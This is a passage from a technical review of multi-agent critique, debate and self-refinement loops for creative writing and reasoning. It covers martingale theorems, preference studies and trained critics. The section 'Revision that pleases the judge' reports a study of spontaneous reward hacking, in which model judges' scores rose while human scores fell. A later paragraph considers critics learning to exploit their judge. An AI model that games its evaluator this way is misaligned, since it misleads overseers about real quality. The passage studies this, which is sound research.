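The average suggestion may also do harm, particularly if the draft is already good. The table below assumes that *μ* is −0.5*σ* and gives effects in units of *σ*. It compares a leader that must adopt one of the three suggestions with one that keeps the draft whenever the top suggestion has a negative expected effect after allowing for the leader's own errors.

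| Leader's error (*τ*) | Must adopt a suggestion | May keep the draft |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| *σ* | +0.10 | +0.26 |
| 2*σ* | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| Ranking is random | −0.50 | 0 |

The leader in CritiCS must adopt a suggestion, so if most suggestions were harmful, even a moderately unreliable ranking would make its plans worse on average. Letting the leader keep the draft would prevent this, but only if it allowed for errors in its scores. With errors of 2*σ*, a leader that adopted the top suggestion whenever it scored above zero, without allowing for them, would gain nothing.

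Similar suggestions reduce the gain further. If the effects of the three suggestions have a correlation of 0.6 and *τ* = *σ*, choosing among them gains 0.29*σ* instead of 0.60*σ*.

The leader also selects, but among proposed changes instead of finished texts, which avoids writing out every revision. But the leader has to predict how a change will turn out, which is probably harder than comparing two existing versions.

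### Peer debate as a martingale

Peer debate has no leader. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain assumptions, reading one another's answers does not raise the copies' expected accuracy. They represent a model's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The model gives answer *k* with probability

*α<sub>k</sub>* / (*α*<sub>1</sub> + … + *α<sub>K</sub>*),

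where *α<sub>k</sub>* is the weight on answer *k* and *K* is the number of possible answers. After each round, the model adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

For example, suppose five copies each put a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the only wrong one, so each has a 60 percent chance of being right. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, which raises the weight on the right answer to 6 + 3 = 9 out of 15, still 60 percent. If four answer correctly, the chance of being right rises to 67 percent, and if only two do, it falls to 53 percent.

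A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. The belief in the right answer is a martingale here, so debate adds variance without improving the average. Debate can also make the majority vote that follows less accurate, because the copies now lean in the same direction. In the example, the vote is right 68.3 percent of the time before the exchange and 67.5 percent after it.

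The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. Choi and colleagues show that this condition holds if all copies start with the same beliefs and read all the others. It also holds if each copy reads only its own earlier answers, which they describe as a form of iterative self-refinement.

A stronger assumption is that models count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A sound proof and a careless guess then carry equal weight, so the theorem doesn't show whether good criticism helps. It does show that exchanging answers isn't enough to improve the average, and that any improvement must come from a tendency to give right answers more weight than their number alone would give them.

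Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five copies over five rounds on seven benchmarks. In many cases it barely changed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy went from 82.3 to 83.4 percent on common-sense questions and from 79.0 to 78.7 percent on choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. But on formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4 to 40.5 percent, which looks more like systematic harm than a fair game.

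Choi and colleagues checked this more directly, using a version of debate in which each copy reads only some of the others. They ran the next round five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before. On formal logic, the two differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in all six comparisons, three for Qwen and three for Llama 3.1 8B.

Average accuracy can stay flat during a debate even if models do more than count answers. Criticism might correct as many answers as it spoils, or the models might hardly change their answers at all. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found little change when committees of recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debated 50 opinion questions. Even when the prompt told the models to challenge one another, they seldom changed their answers, and in every type of committee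 more than 90 percent of final choices matched the initial ones. These questions have no right answers, so the results don't measure accuracy. But they suggest that some debates may leave accuracy unchanged because the models rarely change their answers. Such debates would also give a later judge little variety to choose from.

Choi and colleagues also tried locking each copy's answer as soon as it was correct. This raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds and a vote from 50.0 to 68.3 percent. Locking sets the break rate to zero but, like Yang and colleagues' test, requires knowing the right answers. A practical version, which let each copy keep its answer if it matched the previous majority, raised average accuracy over the seven benchmarks from 70.8 to 75.2 percent, although a vote without any debate did slightly better.

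### The opposing theorem

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reached the opposite conclusion, that debate beats a majority vote on the initial answers. In their model, each response reflects a "latent concept", an underlying interpretation of the task. A copy of the model that reads the others' responses updates its belief in each concept by Bayes' rule:

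P(*θ* | *x*, *Z*) ∝ P(*x* | *θ*) · P(*θ*) · Π<sub>*j*</sub> P(*z<sub>j</sub>* | *θ*),

where *θ* is a concept, *x* is the task and *Z* is the set of responses *z<sub>j</sub>*. A response that fits the true concept better than any other raises belief in it, so a well-reasoned answer counts for more than a guess.

The theorem assumes that the true concept gives the best chance of a right answer, that the task points towards this concept, and that at least one initial response fits this concept best. It also assumes that responses are independent given the concept. Responses from copies of one model that have read one another's work are unlikely to meet this condition, as Hu and colleagues partly acknowledge.

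The proof has two weaker steps. Hu and colleagues show that a group with a response that fits the true concept does better than a group without one. They then infer that accuracy rises in every round, which doesn't follow, because several misleading responses may outweigh one good one. They also treat the initial vote as about as accurate as the average voter, with an error that becomes negligible in large groups. But a majority vote can be much more accurate than the average voter. Seven independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time reach a correct majority 71 percent of the time, and the advantage grows with more voters. So even if debate improved the individual answers, the argument wouldn't show that debate beats a vote.

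Their results are mixed, but more favourable to debate than those of Choi and colleagues. With seven copies and at most ten rounds, debate beat the initial vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in six. Debate improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on all six benchmarks, including a rise from 77.8 to 81.8 percent on judging which of two responses follows an instruction. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8 to 74.0 percent on judging whether statements about sport were plausible. On one benchmark, most groups were unanimous by the second round, with all seven copies right or all seven wrong. Debate amplified a shared view in both cases, which helps only if that view is usually right.

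### What specialised critics and outside information change

The two theorems differ mainly in whether the exchange contains a signal that favours the truth. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, add such a signal to Choi and colleagues' model. Besides the count of copies that gave it, each answer *k* receives an extra weight *W<sub>k</sub>*, which represents evidence from checking. Belief in the right answer rises above what counting alone would give only if

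*W*<sub>right</sub> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *W<sub>k</sub>* > *Q*,

where *Q* is the belief from counting alone. At a belief of 60 percent, more than 60 percent of the checking evidence must support the right answer, and at 95 percent, more than 95 percent must. The fix and break formula has the same form, because accuracy rises only while *f*/(*f* + *b*) is greater than *a*. A critic that improves weak drafts may therefore harm strong ones.

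Zhao and colleagues found no upward drift with Qwen 2.5 3B, but they found a persistent gain over voting with the newer Qwen 3 4B under the same procedure. This suggests that whether debate is neutral depends partly on how well the model checks answers.

Their accounting also applies to groups. Suppose that on 10 percent of questions, at least one copy gives the right answer but the vote misses it, and debate recovers half of these. Suppose the vote is right on another 80 percent, and debate overturns one in twenty of those. Accuracy then rises by 1 percentage point, because debate adds 5 points and removes 4. Debate may also produce right answers that no copy gave at first, which would add to the gain.

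Specialised critics break the assumption that all the copies are alike. Their differences may raise the chance that one of them proposes a good answer, but don't ensure that the others will recognise it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formalises this distinction. Varied initial answers raise the starting chance of success, but belief remains a martingale after that. Giving more weight to confident answers makes belief in the right answer tend to rise, provided that confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result by adding a "private critique" to each copy's belief update. The critique raises expected accuracy if it gives the right answer a larger share of belief than that answer already had, and the paper proposes training models to criticise in this way.

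Having a leader also breaks the symmetry. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) designed a system in which one leader answers alone and consults other copies only when it is uncertain. They note that the martingale theorem no longer applies, but accuracy need not rise, since an asymmetric exchange could equally favour a mistaken leader. They guarantee a gain only if the copies sometimes supply sound reasoning, the leader benefits when they do, and it otherwise does no worse than keeping its answer. If the leader is uncertain on 30 percent of questions, receives sound reasoning on half of those, and becomes 20 points more accurate where it does, the guaranteed gain is 3 points overall. Much of this result is built into the assumptions, but the last condition matches the case for letting a leader keep the draft.

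Fix and break rates also support consulting others only when the leader is uncertain. On competition mathematics, Yoa and colleagues found that answers with a confidence of at least 0.99 were right 85.5 percent of the time, and those below 0.5 were right 50.9 percent of the time. If revision fixed 30 percent of the wrong answers and broke 10 percent of the right ones in both groups, it would raise the accuracy of the uncertain answers by about 10 points and lower that of the confident ones by about 4.

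Outside information is a more dependable way to break neutrality. If a critic runs a program and reports that it crashes on an empty list, the evidence comes from the program's behaviour rather than from another copy of the model. Such a test can raise the fix rate by locating the mistake, and lower the break rate by giving the model no reason to change a working program. It also reduces the errors that critics share, because the result doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. The benefit is limited to what the tests cover, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

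In fiction, a reader's reaction is the closest equivalent to a crash report, and another copy of the model can only predict that reaction. Measuring *D* therefore requires readers to compare revised stories with their drafts.

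## Preference studies of creative writing

In 2024, Bae and Kim compared story plans from CritiCS with plans from DOC, the generator that CritiCS starts from. For each of 300 story premises, three annotators compared the two plans, both written by GPT-3.5. On each quality, an annotator could prefer one plan, call both about equally good or call neither good. A "both" answer counts for each system, so the two systems' scores can add up to more than 100. For the text stage, the annotators compared three marked sentences per story, not whole stories.

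| What annotators judged | DOC | CritiCS | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: creative | 57.3 | 84.3 | 0.52 |
| Plan: interesting | 57.6 | 85.0 | 0.23 |
| Plan: coherent | 67.3 | 77.9 | 0.40 |
| Plan: close to the premise | 95.1 | 96.0 | 0.19 |
| Sentences: creative | 70.7 | 89.3 | 0.32 |
| Sentences: interesting | 69.9 | 80.0 | 0.38 |
| Sentences: coherent | 69.1 | 71.9 | 0.34 |
| Sentences: consistent in style | 76.9 | 80.0 | 0.34 |

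Readers clearly found the revised plans more creative and more interesting, and somewhat more coherent. But the two creativity scores for plans add up to about 142 percent, so at least 42 percent of the creativity judgments were "both". Among the judgments that favoured one plan, CritiCS won at least 73 percent on creativity and at least 60 percent on coherence. The annotators agreed moderately about which plan was more creative, but much less about which was more interesting. Their agreement on closeness to the premise was low because nearly everyone answered "both".

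The sentence scores are weaker evidence about the stories. The survey pointed out three altered sentences that someone reading several thousand words might not notice. The critics were also told to look for vivid images and a distinctive voice, and the creativity question asked about unique or rich expression. A high score therefore shows mainly that the loop followed its prompts.

### Criticism, selection and the brief

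A similar doubt applies to the plans. The critics pushed for originality, while DOC ran in its standard form. A single prompt asking DOC for an unusual plan might have produced some of the same gains in preference. Bae and Kim also did not test a version with only one critic, or one in which the writer had as many generations as the loop.

Selection alone could produce a preference of this size. If a judge picks the best of *n* independent drafts and readers compare it with one more draft by the same writer, the selected draft wins with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the best. That is 75 percent for three drafts, close to the 73 percent for creativity, and 94 percent for 17 drafts, roughly the number of calls in a CritiCS run.

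The calculation assumes that the judge and the readers rank drafts in the same way. But GPT-4, which picks the final plan in CritiCS, agreed only modestly with individual annotators about creativity (kappa 0.33 to 0.46). It also chose among similar versions of one plan. Selection therefore probably explains only part of the preference, and the size of that part can't be determined without an equal-budget control.

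GPT-4 was also a stronger model than GPT-3.5, which wrote the plans, and DOC did not use GPT-4. Bae and Kim then used GPT-4 as the writer for both systems and had annotators compare ten plans. CritiCS still led on creativity (100 against 65), coherence (95 against 80) and, more narrowly, interest (80 against 75). In another ten-story test, against the older generator Re3, CritiCS led on creativity by 65 to 10 and tied on interest at 65. Readers can apparently find a plan more original without finding it more interesting, although ten stories are too few to say how often this happens.

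There is less evidence for the individual parts of the loop. Bae and Kim give only examples to support the leader and the use of three separate criteria. In one example, about a boy who finds a package of cash, the critics added an ethical dilemma and a digital art group when they all looked for original themes. When each critic had a different criterion, the new plan began with the boy's later success and told the rest in flashbacks.

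GPT-4 compared 100 pairs of plans and preferred those from critics with personas over those from critics without them on every quality. Annotators who checked ten plans found that the difference was mostly in coherence (95 against 70) and that creativity differed little (65 against 60). If this holds more widely, tailored personas help mainly by keeping suggestions relevant to the plot.

GPT-4 rated the plans as more creative but less coherent over the rounds, yet readers found the final plans more coherent than DOC's. Perhaps the first revision makes a plan more coherent and later ones make it less so, or perhaps the evaluator tends to pick the more coherent versions. Human ratings of the rejected plans would help to distinguish these explanations, but the annotators rated only the plans that the evaluator chose.

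### Scores for peer review among writers

Li and colleagues tested their leaderless loop, LLM Review, in January 2026. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, wrote science-fiction stories for 100 prompts. GPT-4o scored each story from 0 to 5 on scientific ideas, speculative logic, characters, world-building and ethical themes. Averaged over these criteria, the scores were:

- 3.54 for a single draft
- 3.64 for the version with a teacher
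- 3.74 for debate
- 3.84 for a discussion in which writers with personas read one another's drafts
- 4.00 for LLM Review

Most criteria peaked at three rounds. Scientific ideas and logic improved slightly until the fourth round and then declined.

The spread of scores changed more than the average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 for single drafts and about 0.3 for LLM Review. Single drafts averaged 3.54 on a scale that ends at 5, so a standard deviation of 1.1 suggests that many were as good as a typical reviewed story, while some were very poor. A judge that discarded the poor ones could raise the average without any criticism. LLM Review takes about as much compute as nine drafts, so the obvious control is the best of nine, which Li and colleagues did not include. Some of the spread may come from difficult prompts, and extra drafts would not remove that part. Debate had nearly the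 same narrow spread as LLM Review, so the effect is not specific to peer review.

Nine students also rated the stories, but only those from LLM Review. Their average scores, from 3.94 to 4.02 across the five criteria, almost matched GPT-4o's, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.61 to 0.69. This agreement supports GPT-4o's scores for those stories. It doesn't show that people prefer LLM Review's stories to single drafts, because nobody rated the single drafts, and GPT-4o could have scored those too harshly.

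There is some reason for caution about GPT-4o's scores as judge. They were highest (4.01 to 4.30) when GPT-4o also wrote the stories, though these departed less from classic science fiction than Llama's did. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours its own work, but it is also a much stronger writer than Llama 3.2 3B, so the higher scores may be deserved.

### How much each revision adds

The first revision tends to bring the largest gain. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (Valdivia and Burelli, 2026) describes a board game for children aged three to six. The players choose elements such as a main character, a place and an important object, and a small model, Gemma 2 2B, writes a story around them. An editor model scores how well the story uses these elements and explains the score, and Gemma then revises the story. Valdivia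 and Burelli simulated about 1,000 combinations of elements with five different editors, each of which scored five successive versions.

| Editor | First version | Second version | Fifth version | Share of gain from first revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 82 | 91 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 82 | 87 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 79 | 89 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 81 | 86 | 58% |
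| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 81 | 86 | 55% |

The first revision produced the largest gain for every editor, but more than half of the total gain for only three of them. The scores are weak evidence that the stories improved, because each editor scored the results of its own advice. From the second version on, the prompt also told the editor that the story was a revision, included the previous evaluation and asked whether the new story was an improvement, which could raise the score by itself. The editors also scored the same first drafts very differently, with averages from 65 to 79, a range as wide as the largest gain from any revision. Two professional writers and a designer of the game looked at some of the stories informally and thought that coherence and use of the chosen elements had improved.

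Gains also shrink in later rounds in other kinds of work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the first round of feedback raised the average score by 13 percentage points and the next by 5. The number of projects that lost marks rose from 18 of 147 to 35. Part of the overall gain came from correcting faults that set a project's whole score to zero under the grading rules, since fixing one could raise the score a lot.

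Too many rounds of refinement can make answers worse. When the model in *Refine-n-Judge* kept rewriting its answers without a judge to reject bad changes, the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40 percent of the time.

### Revision that pleases the judge

Scores can also rise when the writing doesn't improve. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Three annotators with a background in the humanities then scored each version by the same written criteria, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of rewrites.

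With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores improved in the later rounds.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores seems to depend more on the conversation the writer and the judge share than on their being the same model. When another copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also ceased to be statistically significant when the writer and the judge could see different numbers of earlier versions. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two fall for the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but the first result suggests that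 this is not the whole explanation. A judge that can see its own earlier advice may reward an essay for following it.

Some loops are more prone than others to rewarding a revision for obeying a critic. Valdivia and Burelli's editors saw their earlier evaluations when they scored a revision. The evaluator in CritiCS compares finished plans, so it should be less prone to this.

A more recent test with human readers, using newer models than GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, is more encouraging. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 models write children's stories that illustrate Persian proverbs. In each of three rounds, a critic scored the story and explained its faults, and an editor revised it. Annotators then made blinded comparisons between the first drafts and revisions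 of 40 stories, produced with Gemma 3 27B in every role. By majority vote, they preferred the revision in 65 percent of cases. If readers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time, so the result favours revision but is not conclusive.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model judge, also gave the revised stories higher scores for fidelity to the proverb, creativity and overall quality. But its score changes poorly predicted which individual revisions people liked. The strongest correlation, for creativity, was 0.24 and not statistically significant. Such a judge might correctly detect that revision helps on average and still often keep the wrong version of a particular story.

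A judge may also prefer general polish to the change that a reader asked for. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) covers cases in which a model fixed a fault when it saw a real user's complaint but missed the fault when it rewrote the answer without the complaint. The model then rewrote the faulty version again, once with the complaint and once without. The judge preferred the new version made with the complaint to the faulty version, but preferred the new version made without the complaint to both. Comparing only the first pair, in which one answer had been rewritten once more than the other, would have suggested that the judge favored the requested change.

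### Independent drafts as a control

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-refinement with choosing the best of several independent drafts, using about the same number of generations for each. The tests of CritiCS and LLM Review lack this comparison. The study used two small models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on scientific ideas, argumentative essays, practical puzzles and general creative writing. For the independent drafts, a model wrote five and another copy of it chose the best. Self-refinement ran for two rounds, which took about five generations (one draft, two criticisms and two rewrites). A much larger model scored the results out of 100.

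Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the outputs of five separate runs on the same request differed. They converted each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the similarity of every pair. If *λ<sub>i</sub>* are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by five, the variety score is

exp( −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *λ<sub>i</sub>* log *λ<sub>i</sub>* ).

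The score is the effective number of different outputs, from 1 if all five have the same meaning to 5 if they are entirely distinct. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Method | Quality, Qwen | Quality, Gemma | Variety, Qwen | Variety, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 69.8 | 78.1 | 1.96 | 2.18 |
| Best of five drafts | 71.2 | 79.3 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Self-refinement | 72.3 | 81.2 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
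| Debate | 77.8 | 83.2 | 1.91 | 2.08 |
| Debate with domain personas | 78.1 | 83.0 | 2.01 | 2.20 |
| Debate designed for variety | 77.8 | 82.9 | 2.41 | 2.56 |

Self-refinement, which criticises and rewrites one draft, scored 1 to 2 points higher on average than selection, which chooses one of five drafts. On general creative writing, the task closest to fiction, the two were about equal: self-refinement scored 76.6 and selection 76.5 with Qwen, and 80.2 and 80.9 with Gemma. The same small model wrote the five drafts and chose among them, and a better judge would probably have improved the results of selection.

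Debate scored highest, and Nguyen and colleagues credit the exchange between copies, since the selection condition also used five copies. But each copy wrote three versions in the debate, so a fair control would choose among 15 independent drafts. The preference for debate is probably not just a quirk of the scoring model. On 120 pairs that compared debate with a single draft or self-refinement, the model's choices matched those of the majority of human annotators 81 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

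Quality also rose from round to round in Nguyen and colleagues' own version of debate, but accuracy did not in Choi and colleagues' tests. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the martingale theorem does not apply to stories because it assumes a fixed set of possible answers, whereas a story can improve by degrees.

### Variety across outputs

A loop could improve individual stories but give everyone similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary debate reduced variety compared with a single draft in all eight combinations of model and task, though usually only slightly. Choosing among independent drafts had almost no effect on variety, so the loss seems to come from the copies reading one another's work. Self-refinement, in which a model reads only its own drafts and criticisms, produced more variety than a single draft in six combinations, the same in one and less in one.

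Giving debaters domain personas, such as scientist or lawyer, restored variety to about the level of single drafts. Nguyen and colleagues increased variety more by assigning each copy of the model a way of thinking, such as logical, emotional or analogical, and letting it read only the two answers least like its own. The outputs were about a quarter more varied than those of ordinary debate and similar in quality. In a comparison on 40 requests, human annotators found the outputs more varied for 35.

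Outputs can converge quickly even when they come from different models. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, found that solutions from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini became more alike after one round in which the models read one another's work, although the tasks were optimisation problems and the effect may differ in writing. Running such a system again does not restore much variety either. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), different random seeds changed only the surface of the outputs.

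Criticism without this exchange of drafts can have the opposite effect. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental results. They fixed the initial hypotheses and ran the rest of the process several times. Without criticism, every rerun arrived at the same mechanisms, according to a model judge. With one round of criticism, 58 to 76 percent of matched hypotheses differed between reruns. The first round also moved the hypotheses away from the uncriticised versions by 34.5 percentage points more than this variation between reruns could explain. Going from one round to five added only 1.3 points.

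Criticism changed that system's outputs, but it is unknown whether it improved them, because nobody had yet established the true mechanisms. Although the writer accepted 61 percent of the critics' demands, this does not show that the demands were sound.

For story-writing loops, the evidence on variety is less direct. Li and colleagues designed LLM Review to keep writers from converging, but their novelty measures compare each new story with about 1,000 classic science-fiction books, not with the other new stories, so the new stories could differ greatly from the classics and still resemble one another. Habibzadeh and colleagues compared each story with others written for the same proverb and found that revision made the story slightly less distinctive but moved it further from the human-written version.

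CritiCS may also lead many plans to rely on the same few devices, because its critics apply the same criteria every time, including a short list of devices such as flashbacks and shifts of viewpoint. Bae and Kim's annotators compared two plans for one premise at a time, so their ratings could not show whether this happened across the 300 revised plans.

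## Experiments that vary what the feedback says

To find out what a critic contributes, an experimenter can give one reviser the same draft several times and change only the feedback. If the revision prompt and the judge stay the same, any difference in the scores comes from the feedback, apart from chance in the sampling. The experiment needs a version with no feedback, because a model may improve a text just by rewriting it. It also needs a version with a critique of a different text, which has the style of real criticism but no bearing on the draft. The studies of CritiCS and LLM Review had neither control.

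In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) used both on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks with its own model judge. Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote every draft and revision. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | 73.34 | 1.01 |
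| Trained 8B critic, critique of a different text | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| Untrained 120B critic, critique of this text | 73.82 | 1.49 |
| Trained 8B critic, critique of this text | 75.11 | 2.78 |

The trained critic's critiques raised scores by at least 1.77 points more than any of the three controls did. The critic's writing style can't explain this, because the mismatched critiques came from the same critic. The mismatched critiques may even have done some harm, since the reviser scored 0.42 points higher with no feedback. Kim and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures, but average scores in their other WritingBench tests varied by only about 0.1 points between repeated runs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.77.

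Selection can't explain the improvement either, because the averages include every revision and no judge chose between a revision and its draft. By the judge's scores, criticism raised the average quality of the drafts and did more than add variance. It is still unclear whether readers would agree with the judge.

### How the critic learned

The trained critic started as another copy of Qwen3 8B. Kim and colleagues trained it by trial and error:

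1. The writer produces a draft.
2. The critic writes four different critiques of it.
3. The writer revises the same draft four times, once for each critique.
4. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the draft, a critique and the resulting revision together, and gives the critique a reward from 1 to 10.
5. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those with above-average rewards, and less likely to write ones like the rest.

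Before it settles on a reward, the judge scores four things separately: whether the critique identifies a real and important fault, whether the revision follows it, whether the revision is better on that particular point, and whether both remain faithful to the instruction. The training signal for critique *i* is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the four rewards) / (their standard deviation),

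where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its reward. If the four rewards are 4, 6, 6 and 8, the signals are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. A critic therefore gets no credit for an easy draft that improves under any advice.

Simpler rewards worked less well. One version rewarded the critic whenever the revision was better than the draft, and its critiques gained 2.11 points. This reward can credit useless advice, because the writer may have improved the text without using the advice. Another version rewarded critiques that looked good to a judge that never saw the revision, and gained 1.90 points. This reward can favour sound advice that the writer cannot carry out.

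A critic trained on a judge's scores might learn to raise those scores without helping the writer. To check the reward, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions again. The two judges agreed on 78 percent of the pairs that neither scored as a tie. This agreement makes it less likely that the reward reflects one model's quirks. But the critiques came from the untrained Qwen3 8B, so the check doesn't show whether the critic learned to exploit the judge during training.

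### Critiques that look better than they work

The 120B critic is fifteen times the size of the trained one, yet its critiques produced only about half the gain. Kim and colleagues investigated this by replacing 8B critics with 32B or 70B models, without any training, and keeping the draft and reviser the same. A judge that read the instruction, draft and critique, but not the revision, rated the larger critics higher in all five comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.33 points out of ten. But the revisions didn't follow the larger critics' critiques more closely. Adherence fell in two comparisons and rose by less than 0.04 in the other three.

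The larger critics raised the revisions' scores slightly, by 0.02 to 0.15 points out of ten (0.2 to 1.5 points on the 100-point scale above). A larger reviser helped more, raising scores by 0.31 to 0.56 points with the same draft and critique. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the larger reviser's ability to carry out the advice. That is probably part of the reason, but a 32B model would also improve a 4B model's draft without any advice, and this comparison has no control for that.

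Kim and colleagues picked examples in which the better-looking critique had worked worse, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. For a martial-arts story about calligraphy, the 8B critic asked for a former rival and a stronger mentor, and the reviser added both. The 32B critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser adopted a few of the symbols, left the rival out of the climax and kept the preachy dialogue. For a love poem, the larger critic asked for 12 to 14 lines and the reviser wrote 17.

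How useful a suggestion is therefore depends on whether the reviser can follow it. The leader in CritiCS ranks suggestions by how much they should improve the plan, but its instructions don't tell it to consider the reviser's ability. It could choose an ambitious suggestion that the reviser only partly carries out.

### Training the writer on its revisions

Kim and colleagues next used the revisions to train the writer to write better first drafts. A judge that couldn't see the critique compared each revision with its draft. The researchers took 6,000 pairs in which the judge preferred the revision and applied direct preference optimization, which trained the writer to make the revision more probable and the draft less so. The trained writer then worked without a critic.

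Qwen3 8B's WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 75.41 with pairs from the untrained 120B critic, and to 75.96 with pairs from the trained critic. Alternating critic and writer training for three rounds, which kept the critic up to date with the writer's changing faults, raised the score to 76.72. Critics also helped more when they were trained with the writer they were later used to improve. Qwen3 8B gained 3.63 points with a critic trained on its own outputs, compared with 2.75 with one trained on Qwen3 4B's and 2.29 with one trained on Llama 3.2 3B's.

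The trained critic led the untrained one by 0.55 points here, compared with 1.29 in direct revision. A likely reason is that the filter removed revisions spoiled by bad advice, so the result reflects both criticism and selection. The experiment also lacks the most useful control, a writer trained on revisions made without a critique. Such training might have produced some of the three-point rise.

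People took part only at this stage. Three students compared pairs of texts for 50 prompts without knowing which system had written each one. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with the new critic to the original writer by 42 to 3, with 5 ties. They also preferred it to the writer trained with the 120B critic by 35 to 7, with 7 ties, and preferred the version trained in turns to the single-stage one by 36 to 5, with 8 ties. These margins are large even though the automatic scores differed by less than a point, so the improvement was not simply an artifact of the automatic judge. But the students compared writers after training. They did not compare revisions based on matched and mismatched critiques, which would test the criticism itself.

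### When the feedback is other copies' answers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) varied the feedback in peer debate. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. Depending on the condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning, read reasoning about unrelated problems, or saw only its own previous answer. Every condition ended with a vote among ten, so voting can't account for the differences between the conditions.

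GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the vote was right.

| Test and model | Peer answers | Irrelevant reasoning | No peer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
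| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Showing models their peers' answers produced worse results than giving them no peer input in all six comparisons, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly for reading. Ministral did especially badly on mathematics, where copies with the right answer abandoned it 70 percent of the time after reading their peers' answers.

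Relevance helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but here Qwen did better on mathematics when given reasoning about other problems. This may be partly because the irrelevant text contained sound arithmetic, which could serve as a worked example. The experiments also used different kinds of feedback. A critique points to a fault and leaves the reviser to fix it, whereas a peer's answer offers a replacement that the reviser can adopt without finding any fault.

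Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity, and report that up to 85.5 percent of copies gave the answer most common among their peers. That figure is for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where 87.2 percent of the copies agreed before reading anything, so it seems to include copies that held that answer from the start. A better measure is agreement at the end, which was 90.1 percent with peer answers and 81.7 percent without them, so the copies did converge, but by less than the 85.5 percent figure suggests.

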